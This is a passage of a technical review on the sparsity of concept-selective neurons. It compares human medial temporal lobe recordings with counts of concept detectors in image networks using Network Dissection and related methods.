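Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person, place or thing in very different pictures, and often to its name too. The region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for memory. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) described the neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, along with many others. The eight patients had severe epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up electrical impulses, or spikes, from nearby neurons. Software sorted the spikes by shape into 993 units, made up of 343 single neurons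 and 650 multi-units.

In a morning screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, six times each. The experimenters quickly identified the pictures that had made some unit respond, then held a later testing session in which they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with other pictures. The testing session therefore served as held-out data. A unit that fired by chance at one picture during screening is unlikely to fire later for several different photographs of the same person.

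A response had to exceed the unit's average baseline firing by five standard deviations and contain at least two spikes. The two-spike minimum prevents a single spike from counting as a response in a quiet neuron. The Aniston unit, for example, averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline period, so the first criterion alone would have required only 0.82 spikes.

In the testing sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture. Quian Quiroga and colleagues then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each unit's firing separated its preferred subject from the other pictures. They compared this area with the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, and for 51 units the real set had a larger area than all 99. The Aniston unit perfectly separated seven photographs of her among 87 pictures, with an area of 1.00. Another unit responded to Halle Berry's written name, photographs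 of her, a drawing of her and pictures of her as Catwoman. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object.

One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the experimenters treated the two buildings as one landmark. The patient's label was the right one for the concept, even though it was factually wrong for the temple.

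These numbers are weak evidence of how many neurons respond to each concept. The testing sessions used pictures that had already made some unit respond, and even a screening session covers only about a hundred of the many thousands of things a patient can recognise.

### From a hundred pictures to a sparsity

If a neuron stays silent for 100 pictures, it might respond to one thing in a hundred or to one in a million. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked out how to estimate which is more likely. They defined a neuron's sparsity $a$ as the fraction of all represented things to which it responds, and they treated each response as a yes or a no. If the pictures are independent, the probability that a neuron responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures is binomial:

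$$P(s \mid a) = \binom{S}{s} a^s (1-a)^{S-s}$$

This gives the probability of the data for a known sparsity. Bayes' rule reverses it and gives the probability of each sparsity for known data. Waydo and colleagues began by treating all values of $a$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which leads to

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s} a^s (1-a)^{S-s}$$

The curve peaks at $s/S$, and its mean is $(s+1)/(S+2)$. If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, its most likely sparsity is 1% and the mean is about 2%. If it responds to none, its most likely sparsity is 0, but the mean is still about 1%.

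That last 1% comes largely from the starting assumption. Forty silent neurons analysed separately would each give the same curve, although their combined 4,000 trials without a response suggest a much lower sparsity. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed each session as a whole. They assumed that all neurons share one sparsity, and used the number of units that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that made at least one unit respond.

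They applied this method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. With a response threshold of five standard deviations, the mean sparsity was 0.54%, and the averaged curve peaked at 0.23%. With a threshold of three, the mean was 1.2% and the peak was 0.70%. Even with this method, the choice of threshold changes the estimate by a factor of two or three. They concluded that the sparsity most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

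The human medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a sparsity of 0.54% means that a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. If adults recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, as an older estimate holds, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A neuron that responds only to Jennifer Aniston during a half-hour session would probably respond to dozens of other things that the patient was not shown.

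Waydo and colleagues checked the model against an average session. At a sparsity of 0.54%, it predicts that about 16 units will respond to about 18 pictures. In the actual sessions, an average of 8 units responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues considered this agreement very good and pointed out that sessions varied in size, but only half as many units responded as predicted. A sparsity of 0.23% gives the right number of units, about 8, but predicts responses to only 8 pictures. No single sparsity matches both numbers, because the responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts when all neurons share one sparsity.

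### Two populations of neurons

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped the assumption of a shared sparsity. They used published data on 1,194 units in the hippocampus, recorded while patients saw an average of 97 pictures. The only numbers they needed were how many units responded to no pictures, to one, to two and so on. The table compares these with the numbers expected from the binomial formula, using their fitted values:

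| Pictures that activated the unit | Units observed | Expected with one sparsity (0.26%) | Expected with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 21 |

If every neuron had the same sparsity, only two or three units would have responded to three or more pictures, but 32 did, and too many responded to none. Magyar and Collins measured the misfit with a chi-squared statistic, which was about 510 when about 4 would be normal. Adding a group of completely silent neurons lowered it to 20, where about 3 would be normal. Their best model has two active populations. About 7% of the cells (6% in their detailed table) respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the rest respond to only 0.1%. This model lowered the statistic to 2.3, where about 2 is normal. The same kind of model fitted the entorhinal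 cortex well, but it was less reliable for the amygdala and poor for the parahippocampal cortex.

The probability that a neuron stays silent for all of 100 pictures is very different in the two populations:

$$(1-0.026)^{100} \approx 0.07 \qquad\qquad (1-0.001)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

Out of 1,000 neurons, 70 belong to the more active population, and about 65 of these respond at least once. Of the other 930, only about 88 do. The more active population is thus 7% of all cells but over 40% of the cells that respond, and over 90% of those that respond to two or more pictures. Researchers who study the neurons that respond therefore have a very unusual sample.

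Separating the neurons into an active population and a quiet majority changes the number of concepts per neuron much more than the number of neurons per concept. The average sparsity across both populations is about 0.28%, so if the hippocampal figures held for all billion neurons, a picture would activate almost 3 million, which is within the range of Waydo and colleagues' estimates. Neurons would respond to an average of 55 of 20,000 recognisable objects, but a neuron in the active population would respond to about 520 and one in the quiet majority to about 20.

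Magyar and Collins don't claim that there are two types of cell. Their data can't distinguish one population from several with similar sparsities, so 0.1% is best read as an average over the quiet majority. They also suggest that the division depends on the kind of stimulus. A neuron that hardly responds to pictures of famous people might respond to many tunes, and vice versa.

False positives are a bigger worry for the quiet population. Each of its neurons responds to an average of 0.1 pictures per session. If the response criterion let through one false response per 1,000 trials, neurons that never really respond would produce the same counts. Magyar and Collins state that the false-positive rate has to be well below the sparsity, but the counts they fitted can't show whether it was. Any false responses would mean that most neurons are even quieter than estimated and that fewer of the recorded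 responses are related to concepts. Retesting the same neurons with new pictures, as in 2005, could distinguish real responses from false ones.

### The relation between sparsity and concepts per neuron

A picture can bring more than one concept to mind. A photograph of Jennifer Aniston might also activate the neurons for *Friends* or for Lisa Kudrow. Suppose that a brain represents $C$ concepts, that a stimulus activates $A$ of them, and that a neuron serves $c$ of them. Each activated concept has a probability of $c/C$ of being one of the neuron's own. If these probabilities are small, they add up, and the probability that the neuron responds is

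$$\text{sparsity} \approx \frac{A \times c}{C}$$

that is, concepts active times concepts per cell, divided by the total number of concepts. In a local code with one concept active at a time, the sparsity would be $1/C$.

Magyar and Collins think that 10,000 to 30,000 is far too low for $C$. People know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures from a single day. If individual memories count as concepts, the total could reach hundreds of thousands or millions. They illustrate this with $C = 10^6$ and a sparsity of $6 \times 10^{-4}$, their estimate for the quiet majority after allowing for units that contain two neurons. Then

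$$A \times c \approx 6 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^6 = 600$$

A neuron might equally respond to 600 concepts while a picture activates one, to 20 while a picture activates 30, or to just one while a picture activates 600. Magyar and Collins conclude that even this low sparsity is much too high for a local code. Their conclusion is right as long as a picture activates only a few concepts.

The total number of concepts is just as uncertain. Waydo and colleagues considered the possibility that these neurons signal whether something is recent or familiar, and represent only a few hundred things at a time. With $C = 300$ and a sparsity of 0.54%, $A \times c$ is about 1.6. The same recordings would then be compatible with one or two concepts per neuron.

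The formula also affects the number of neurons per concept. The first section's relation $C \times n = N \times c$ for a network with $N$ neurons gives

$$n \approx \frac{N \times \text{sparsity}}{A}$$

so the 5 million neurons that Waydo and colleagues calculated are the neurons per picture. If a picture activates ten concepts, each concept has about 500,000. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite the 2006 paper for fewer than a million neurons per concept, which is lower than the 2 to 5 million it actually gives for a picture. The figures would agree if a typical picture activated at least six concepts.

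### Neurons that the electrodes miss

The estimates so far apply only to neurons that an electrode detected. Waydo and colleagues note that 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode in part of the hippocampus, but researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. Some of the missing neurons may have been silent throughout the session. Others may have fired so rarely that the software lost their spikes among those of more active neighbours. Rey and colleagues show a recording of 17,439 spikes in which a neuron that fired 1% of them responded to the Taj Mahal. The response was visible only after they had sorted the spikes.

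Suppose there are $K$ neurons for every one detected, and the undetected ones never respond. The sparsity of the quiet population then falls by a factor of $K$. The active population keeps its sparsity of 2.6%, since its members respond often enough to be found, but its share of all neurons also falls by a factor of $K$. The estimated number of neurons per concept therefore falls by the same factor. If $K$ is 10, it drops from 3 million neurons per picture to 300,000.

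For this reason Waydo and colleagues call their sparsity an upper bound. They add that the patients knew the people and places in the pictures well, and familiar things probably activate more neurons. Rey and colleagues give another reason: with about 100 pictures, the lowest selectivity that can be measured for a single neuron is 1%. Magyar and Collins could estimate a sparsity of 0.1% because they combined many neurons.

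Some recorded neurons might also play no part in representing objects, and including them would make the sparsity look too low. When Waydo and colleagues repeated their analysis without half of the unresponsive neurons, the mean sparsity rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. But this barely affects the number of neurons per picture, because only about 60% of the neurons, or 600 million, remain, and 0.9% of that is again about 5 million.

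Imaging can avoid part of the problem because it also shows silent cells. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports on a large, dense population of neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. About 0.5% of the cells responded to a given natural image at more than half of their maximum, a much sparser code than earlier single-neuron recordings had suggested. The number doesn't apply to concept cells, because it comes from an early visual area in another species. But the earlier recordings erred in the direction one would expect if electrodes miss quiet neurons.

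Comparisons between brain regions are safer than absolute values if the same equipment and software produced all the data. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* compares regions this way and finds the sparsest odour codes in the amygdala and hippocampus. Even then, the comparison assumes that the electrodes miss a similar share of neurons in each region.

### Why another measure gives 0.3

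Waydo and colleagues contrasted their sparsity of under 1% with a published value of about 33% for a visual area of the monkey brain. Magyar and Collins cite a similar average, 0.34, for cells in the macaque hippocampus. These high values come from the Treves–Rolls measure, the ratio $\langle r \rangle^2 / \langle r^2 \rangle$ from the first section, where $r$ is a neuron's firing rate and the averages are over stimuli. If a neuron is strictly on or off, this ratio matches the fraction of stimuli that activate it. But real neurons usually fire a little for other stimuli too, and these weak responses can dominate the result.

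Take a neuron that fires 20 spikes per second for one stimulus in 1,000. For all the others it averages one spike per second, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its mean rate is about 1.02 and its mean squared rate about 3.36, so the measure is 0.31. If the neuron lost its strong responses entirely, the measure would be 0.34. It reveals almost nothing about the rare stimulus that the neuron selects. When strong responses are rare enough, the measure approaches

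$$\frac{1}{1 + (\Delta r_0 / r_0)^2}$$

where $r_0$ and $\Delta r_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weak responses.

A sparsity of 0.1% and a Treves–Rolls value of 0.3 can therefore describe the same cell. There may still be a real difference between humans and monkeys, but comparing those two numbers can't establish it. The thresholded measure makes sense only if a neuron's strong responses are much larger than the rest. If a neuron always fires quickly and its rate varies only slightly, few stimuli will pass the threshold, and a low sparsity would be misleading.

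Artificial neurons often have many weak activations as well, so the same discrepancy can arise in a network.

### Later recordings

Recent recordings confirm that very selective responses exist, but they rarely measure how many concepts a neuron responds to. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed 1,415 units in 17 patients overnight. They used up to 12 pictures per patient, chosen because a screening session suggested they would produce responses. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one, and 86 of those also responded to the written name.

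The count of 314 out of 339 does not establish that each neuron responds to only one concept. Suppose a neuron responds to one of 12 pictures and has a sparsity of 2.6%, which is enough for it to respond to hundreds of objects. It would still stay silent for the other 11 pictures about 75% of the time. A neuron with a sparsity of 0.1% would do so 99% of the time, and might still respond to many concepts. Niediek and colleagues also note that any of their unresponsive units might have been selective for something they did not show.

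Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, studied memories of individual pictures rather than concepts. Their data included 736 hippocampal neurons and about 72,500 responses, each from one neuron to one picture. The strongest responses were stronger for pictures that patients had seen before than for new ones, and this difference disappeared when the top 0.25% of responses were removed. That percentage resembles the sparsity estimates above, but it was a chosen cutoff, not an estimate. The overall difference was also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07 in the hippocampus alone. It was clearer when a neuron's firing had increased the first time the patient saw the picture, with a p-value of 0.004, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four comparisons.

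Other results look much less sparse. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* uses a model to decode five broad categories of picture from the firing of 721 neurons in 24 people. According to the preprint version, about 19% to 28% of neurons on average contributed nothing to decoding a given category, so more than 70% did contribute. In Magyar and Collins's fit, by comparison, about 0.3% of neurons respond to a typical picture.

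Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions of taking part. A decoder can use changes in a neuron's firing that are too small to pass a threshold of five standard deviations. A broad category also covers many individual things, each of which may have its own neurons. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units while patients saw 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the activity of the whole population recognised the category of images left out of training. So the population carries information about categories as well as individuals, and the number of neurons for "animal" may differ greatly from the number for one particular horse.

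Researchers still disagree about false positives. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, criticise a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, who proposed that some concept cells respond to shared visual features of faces and not to concepts. Cao and colleagues showed each picture once and counted activity two standard deviations above baseline as a response. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 2.3% of pictures would pass that threshold by chance, which is almost exactly the sparsity of Magyar and Collins's active population. Quian Quiroga helped to discover concept cells and so is not neutral, but the objection is serious unless shuffled labels or repeated presentations can rule out chance.

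### When every neuron can be recorded

In an artificial network, an experimenter can read every neuron's activation for every input, without electrodes that can miss quiet cells or spikes that need sorting. The same picture normally produces the same activations each time, so repeating it six times adds no information. Given a concept, a set of labelled images and a criterion, the experimenter can count every selective neuron in the layer without extrapolating from a thousand neurons to a billion.

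The images are still a sample, so chance matches remain, particularly for concepts with few examples. Label shuffles are easy to run on stored activations, and researchers can usually hold back a second set of images.

The list of concepts is also a sample, whether it has 100 pictures of celebrities or the thousand classes of an image collection. As with concept cells, a neuron that matches one listed concept may respond to many others. A neuron that matches none may be permanently inactive, contribute weakly to representing many concepts, or be selective for something nobody labelled. Finding that it activates on some input from a large and varied set rules out only permanent inactivity.

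The method of Magyar and Collins also works here if the experimenter draws the tested concepts at random from a longer list. The experimenter can use the number of neurons that match no concept, one concept, two concepts and so on to check whether one sparsity fits the whole layer, and then to predict the counts for the full list. Real lists are seldom random, though. If a list has 120 dog breeds and no musical instruments, a general dog neuron has 120 chances to match and a violin neuron has none. Predictions for concepts outside such a list are unreliable even when the count for each concept on it is exact.

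## Counting concept detectors in image networks

Selective neurons are easiest to count in image networks, because people have already labelled large collections of pictures, often pixel by pixel. The best-known counts use the method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The method scores every neuron in a layer against more than a thousand concepts by checking whether the neuron is most active in the parts of a picture where the concept appears.

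### How Network Dissection works

1. Collect labelled images. The authors merged several existing collections into one called Broden, with 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. It has 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category.)
2. Run all the images through the network. For each neuron, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
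3. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of the picture, and mark the pixels above that threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels that people labelled with each concept, and score the match by intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images.
5. If the best score is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.
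6. Count the detectors, and count the unique detectors, which are the different concepts that have at least one.

Intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the mask and the concept}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

If a mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,500 and they share 200, then 2,300 pixels are in one or the other and the score is 0.087. The score combines precision and recall, measured over pixels:

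$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

A neuron reaches a score of 0.04 with, for example, a precision of 10% and a recall of 6.25%. This threshold is low, which is consistent with the objection that such neurons make poor classifiers. But it is well above chance, because a mask covering a random 0.5% of pixels would have an expected score of at most about 0.005, however large the concept.

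A neuron with a low IoU can also provide strong evidence for a concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane neuron with an IoU of only 0.09. A simple cutoff on this neuron separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, equivalent to an informedness of 0.71, in a collection the network had not trained on.

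The fixed size of the mask favours some concepts over others. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a perfect mask covers only a tenth of it and scores 0.1. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, no neuron can pass. Broden labels every pixel with one of 11 colours, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and can score at most about 0.055. The most common colours may cover too many pixels for any neuron to pass.

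*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the method, also tests other mask sizes. As this arithmetic predicts, larger masks matched more neurons to colours, textures and large regions. One neuron that had matched horses and another that had matched paintings both matched "brown" instead. The paper uses 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts, so a shortage of colour detectors may come from the method.

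Changing the IoU cut-off also changes the number of detectors, although the ranking of networks reportedly stays the same. Some neurons just below the cut-off may be worth counting. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) builds detectors from directions in activation space and shows some that score under 0.04, many of which still appear to respond to one concept. Zhou and colleagues also expect to miss neurons that respond to things Broden doesn't label, such as the corner of a room, or to things more specific than its labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool.

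Step 5 keeps only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron's row in the grid from the first section can contain at most a single 1. Network Dissection therefore can't show whether a neuron is selective for several concepts, and it may undercount the neurons selective for each concept.

### AlexNet layer by layer

The most detailed table for a single network covers AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Its counts of interpretable neurons are based on human judgment rather than the IoU cut-off. Raters wrote a short phrase describing the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly. Other raters then judged the phrase, and the neuron counted as interpretable if they agreed that the phrase was valid.

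| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable neurons | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
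| Network Dissection labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate from the third onwards. The number of object neurons rises from 2 in conv1 to 127 in conv4, then drops to 114 in conv5, which is a narrower layer. Their share of the layer rises throughout, from 2% in conv1 to 33% in conv4 and 45% in conv5.

The last row shows the share of automatic labels that raters accepted for the interpretable neurons. In conv5, they accepted 71%, compared with 91% of the phrases people had written. In conv1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Counts for early layers are therefore less reliable, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

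The 2020 paper found a similar progression in VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of scene. Neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 different objects and 22 parts, while neurons two layers earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because Bau and colleagues had doubled the mask to 1% of positions, expanded the list to 1,825 concepts, and used a computer vision model in place of human labels. The last layer also matched eight colours, whereas the *Network Dissection* project page by Bau, Zhou and colleagues lists one for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The networks differ, but a larger mask should also match more colours.

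The layer with the most object concepts is not always one of the last. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, a middle layer had the most object and part concepts. The network turns random numbers into pixels, so its final layers are closest to simple colours and edges.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, counted neurons in another way, using only the class labels of ImageNet photographs. They took the $N = 100$ images that activated a neuron most strongly, found the number of classes $M$ that these images came from, and calculated

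$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

The index is 1 if all the images come from one class and 0 if they all come from different classes. In the VGG-M network, about 5% of the neurons in conv3 were quite selective by this measure. By conv5, more than half had an index above 0.6, so their top images came from at most 40 of the 1,000 classes.

This index gives low scores to neurons that detect broad concepts. A neuron for dogs in general might have top images from nearly 70 of ImageNet's roughly 120 breeds, and would then score about 0.3. The index can also give very different neurons the same score. If 61 of a neuron's top images show ladybugs and the other 39 each come from a different class, the index is 0.61, the same as if the images were spread evenly over 40 classes.

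Rafegas and colleagues also measured colour selectivity, and found that the share of colour-selective neurons falls with depth, from 40% in conv1 to 30% in conv2 and around 20% in the deeper layers. They concluded that the number of these neurons decreases too, but it rises because the later layers are larger. Conv1 has 96 neurons, conv2 has 256 and each later layer has 512, which makes about 38 colour-selective neurons in conv1, 77 in conv2 and 100 in each later layer.

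### Why 81 and 194 are both right

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also use the conv5 layer of an AlexNet as their standard example. In the slides for a talk on *Network Dissection*, this layer has 256 neurons, 81 of which are object detectors for 40 different objects, or about two neurons per object. That count seems hard to reconcile with the 194 interpretable neurons in the table.

The biggest difference is that the figure of 194 includes colours, textures, materials, parts and scenes, while the figure of 81 covers only objects. The table has 114 object neurons in conv5. The remaining gap between 114 and 81 probably comes mostly from the criterion, because people accepted some neurons as interpretable that would not pass an IoU threshold of 0.04. The networks also differ, since the slides describe training on 365 kinds of scene and the table comes from a network trained on 205.

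The average of two neurons per object covers only the 40 objects that have at least one neuron, so it can't fall below one. Over all 584 objects in Broden, the average is 0.14.

### Which concepts have several neurons and which have none

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba give object counts for four networks. ResNet is much deeper than AlexNet, and its last convolutional layer has 2,048 neurons, compared with 256 in AlexNet's.

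| Network and training images | Object detectors | Share of layer | Different objects | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 19% | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 32% | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 42% | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 38% | 84 | 9.2 |

The neurons are distributed very unevenly across concepts. Dogs have the most detectors in both networks trained on ImageNet. In the networks trained on scenes, water has the most in AlexNet and airplanes have the most in ResNet.

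Most objects have no detector. Even the ResNet trained on Places has none for 500 of Broden's 584 objects. The network may still represent these objects. A concept can have no detector because its pixels cover too large or too small an area, or because every neuron that responds to it responds better to something else. For example, one neuron in GoogLeNet is active for both horses and dogs, but it can count as a detector for only one of them.

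Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for the same object can prefer different appearances, so a concept with many detectors isn't necessarily represented many times over. For example, some of the many dog neurons in a network trained on ImageNet could be selective for particular breeds or poses, all of which Broden labels "dog". More detectors also didn't mean better ones in ResNet, where the correlation between the number of detectors for an object and their average IoU was only 0.08.

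### Comparing architectures, training tasks and widths

Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes usually produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. But when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG, whose last convolutional layer has a quarter as many neurons as ResNet's, came first.

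The table of four networks shows the same contrast. ResNet's layer is eight times as wide as AlexNet's. When both are trained on Places, ResNet has 9.6 times as many object detectors but detects only twice as many different objects. Most of the extra detectors are for objects that a smaller network already detects, or at least share a Broden label with another detector.

ResNet and AlexNet differ in much more than width, so the paper also tests wider versions of AlexNet. The first has no fully connected layers, has 768 neurons in conv5 instead of 256, and was trained on Places365. Its accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but the layer had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. The paper suggests that AlexNet may be unable to separate any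 more concepts, or that further concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes. The list of concepts could also limit the count, since a new neuron for a particular kind of chair adds no new label.

The right number to compare depends on the question. Imagine copying every neuron in a layer, so that it has twice as many neurons but represents nothing new:

| | Original layer | Layer with every neuron copied |
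|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 256 | 512 |
| Detectors | 80 | 160 |
| Share of neurons that are detectors | 31% | 31% |
| Unique detectors | 40 | 40 |
| Unique detectors per neuron | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Detectors per concept | 2 | 4 |

Raw counts suit comparisons between concepts within one layer, or asking how many neurons someone would have to remove to eliminate a concept. To compare the share of its capacity that each layer gives a concept, the count should be divided by the layer's width. The number of unique detectors measures how many of the listed concepts a layer covers, not how many neurons it devotes to each. Dividing that number by the number of neurons lowers the score of a wide layer that has several detectors for the same concept. All of these comparisons require the same images, list of concepts and thresholds.

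The training task, like the architecture, affects which detectors a network develops. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 networks trained on unlabelled images or video, with tasks such as solving puzzles, predicting sounds or adding colour to grey pictures. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, whereas a network trained to write captions had many object detectors. The network that added colour had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input was grey.

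Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the differences between architectures and tasks are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably. Accuracy hardly changed, at 50.5% with batch normalisation and about 50.0% without it, so a network can perform just as well with far fewer detectors.

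### Rotating a layer

The batch normalisation result raises the question of whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the conv5 layer of AlexNet, which replaced its 256 neurons with 256 weighted mixtures of all the originals. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$ and $Q$ is a random rotation, the new activity is $Qf(x)$.

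Rotation loses no information. If the rest of the original network computes $g(f(x))$, then a network that first reverses the rotation gives exactly the same output:

$$g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The count fell steadily as the rotation increased. The journal version repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

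Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained its upper layers from scratch, once on the original activity and once on a rotated version. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the rotated version.

If most directions matched concepts equally well, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did. Training must therefore have aligned many concepts with individual neurons. One likely reason is that the function that sets negative sums to zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes a concept easier to process when it has its own neuron. This alignment is good evidence that counting neurons in such a layer measures something real about how the network organises information.

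About a fifth of the unique detectors remained after rotation, which gives a baseline for how many a layer would have even if training had not favoured its neurons. Shuffling labels corrects a count for chance matches, but it wouldn't remove these detectors, because a mixture of neurons can genuinely respond to a concept.

Rotation compares single neurons only with random mixtures of neurons. A mixture chosen to match a particular concept could detect it better than either, so the result does not show that a single neuron is the best way to read a concept. It also does not show that the network uses single neurons that way.

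### How many filters a concept needs

Three years before Network Dissection, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) asked in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* whether image networks contain grandmother cells. They defined a grandmother cell for cats as a neuron that fires strongly for all cats and nothing else. They tested the 256 conv5 neurons (which they called filters) in a version of AlexNet on pictures of 20 kinds of object, and used average precision to measure how well each neuron fit the definition. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a neuron that came close.

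They then measured how many filters a classifier needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the highest-ranking 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. The table shows how many filters were needed for 50% and 90% of the full average precision, before any further training on the 20 classes:

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
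|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

For the median class, reaching 90% of the performance takes 40 filters, or 16% of the layer. The counts for all 20 classes add up to 970, so even with so few classes, each of the 256 filters would serve almost four on average. However, different classes tend to use different filters. Agrawal and colleagues compared the top 50 filters for each pair of classes and found little overlap, though related classes were more likely to share filters.

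These numbers measure how widely the useful information is spread across filters, not how many neurons are selective for a class. If a layer had 50 identical dog neurons, a classifier would need only one of them. A classifier can also give a large negative weight to a neuron that helps rule a class out. The number of filters needed depends heavily on the target. Detecting people takes one filter at the 50% target and 15 at the 90% target.

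Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended this approach to the concepts in Broden. For each concept, they compared the single best filter in a layer of AlexNet with a learned weighted combination of all the filters in that layer. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 76% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88% at deciding whether the concept was in the picture. The exceptions were mostly concepts with too few training examples to learn good weights from. In the second task, 103 of the 133 exceptions had 20 or fewer.

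Together with the rotation experiment, these results show that individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do, but usually not as well as mixtures chosen to match them.

Performance levelled off at a number of filters that depended on the task and the type of concept. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 15 filters for scenes and up to 50 for most other types. Marking its pixels took 8 for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The best single filter's mask often missed the concept entirely, as it did in many pictures of dogs. The usual IoU does not reveal these misses because it adds up pixels over the whole collection.

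Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts share the same best filter. About 15% of the filters in conv1 were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task, and in most layers a substantial share of filters were not the best for any concept. One conv5 filter appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals and is useful for sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection would give this filter at most one label, as it does every neuron. Fong and Vedaldi's count gives each concept exactly one neuron, so neither method can fill in the whole grid of neurons and concepts.

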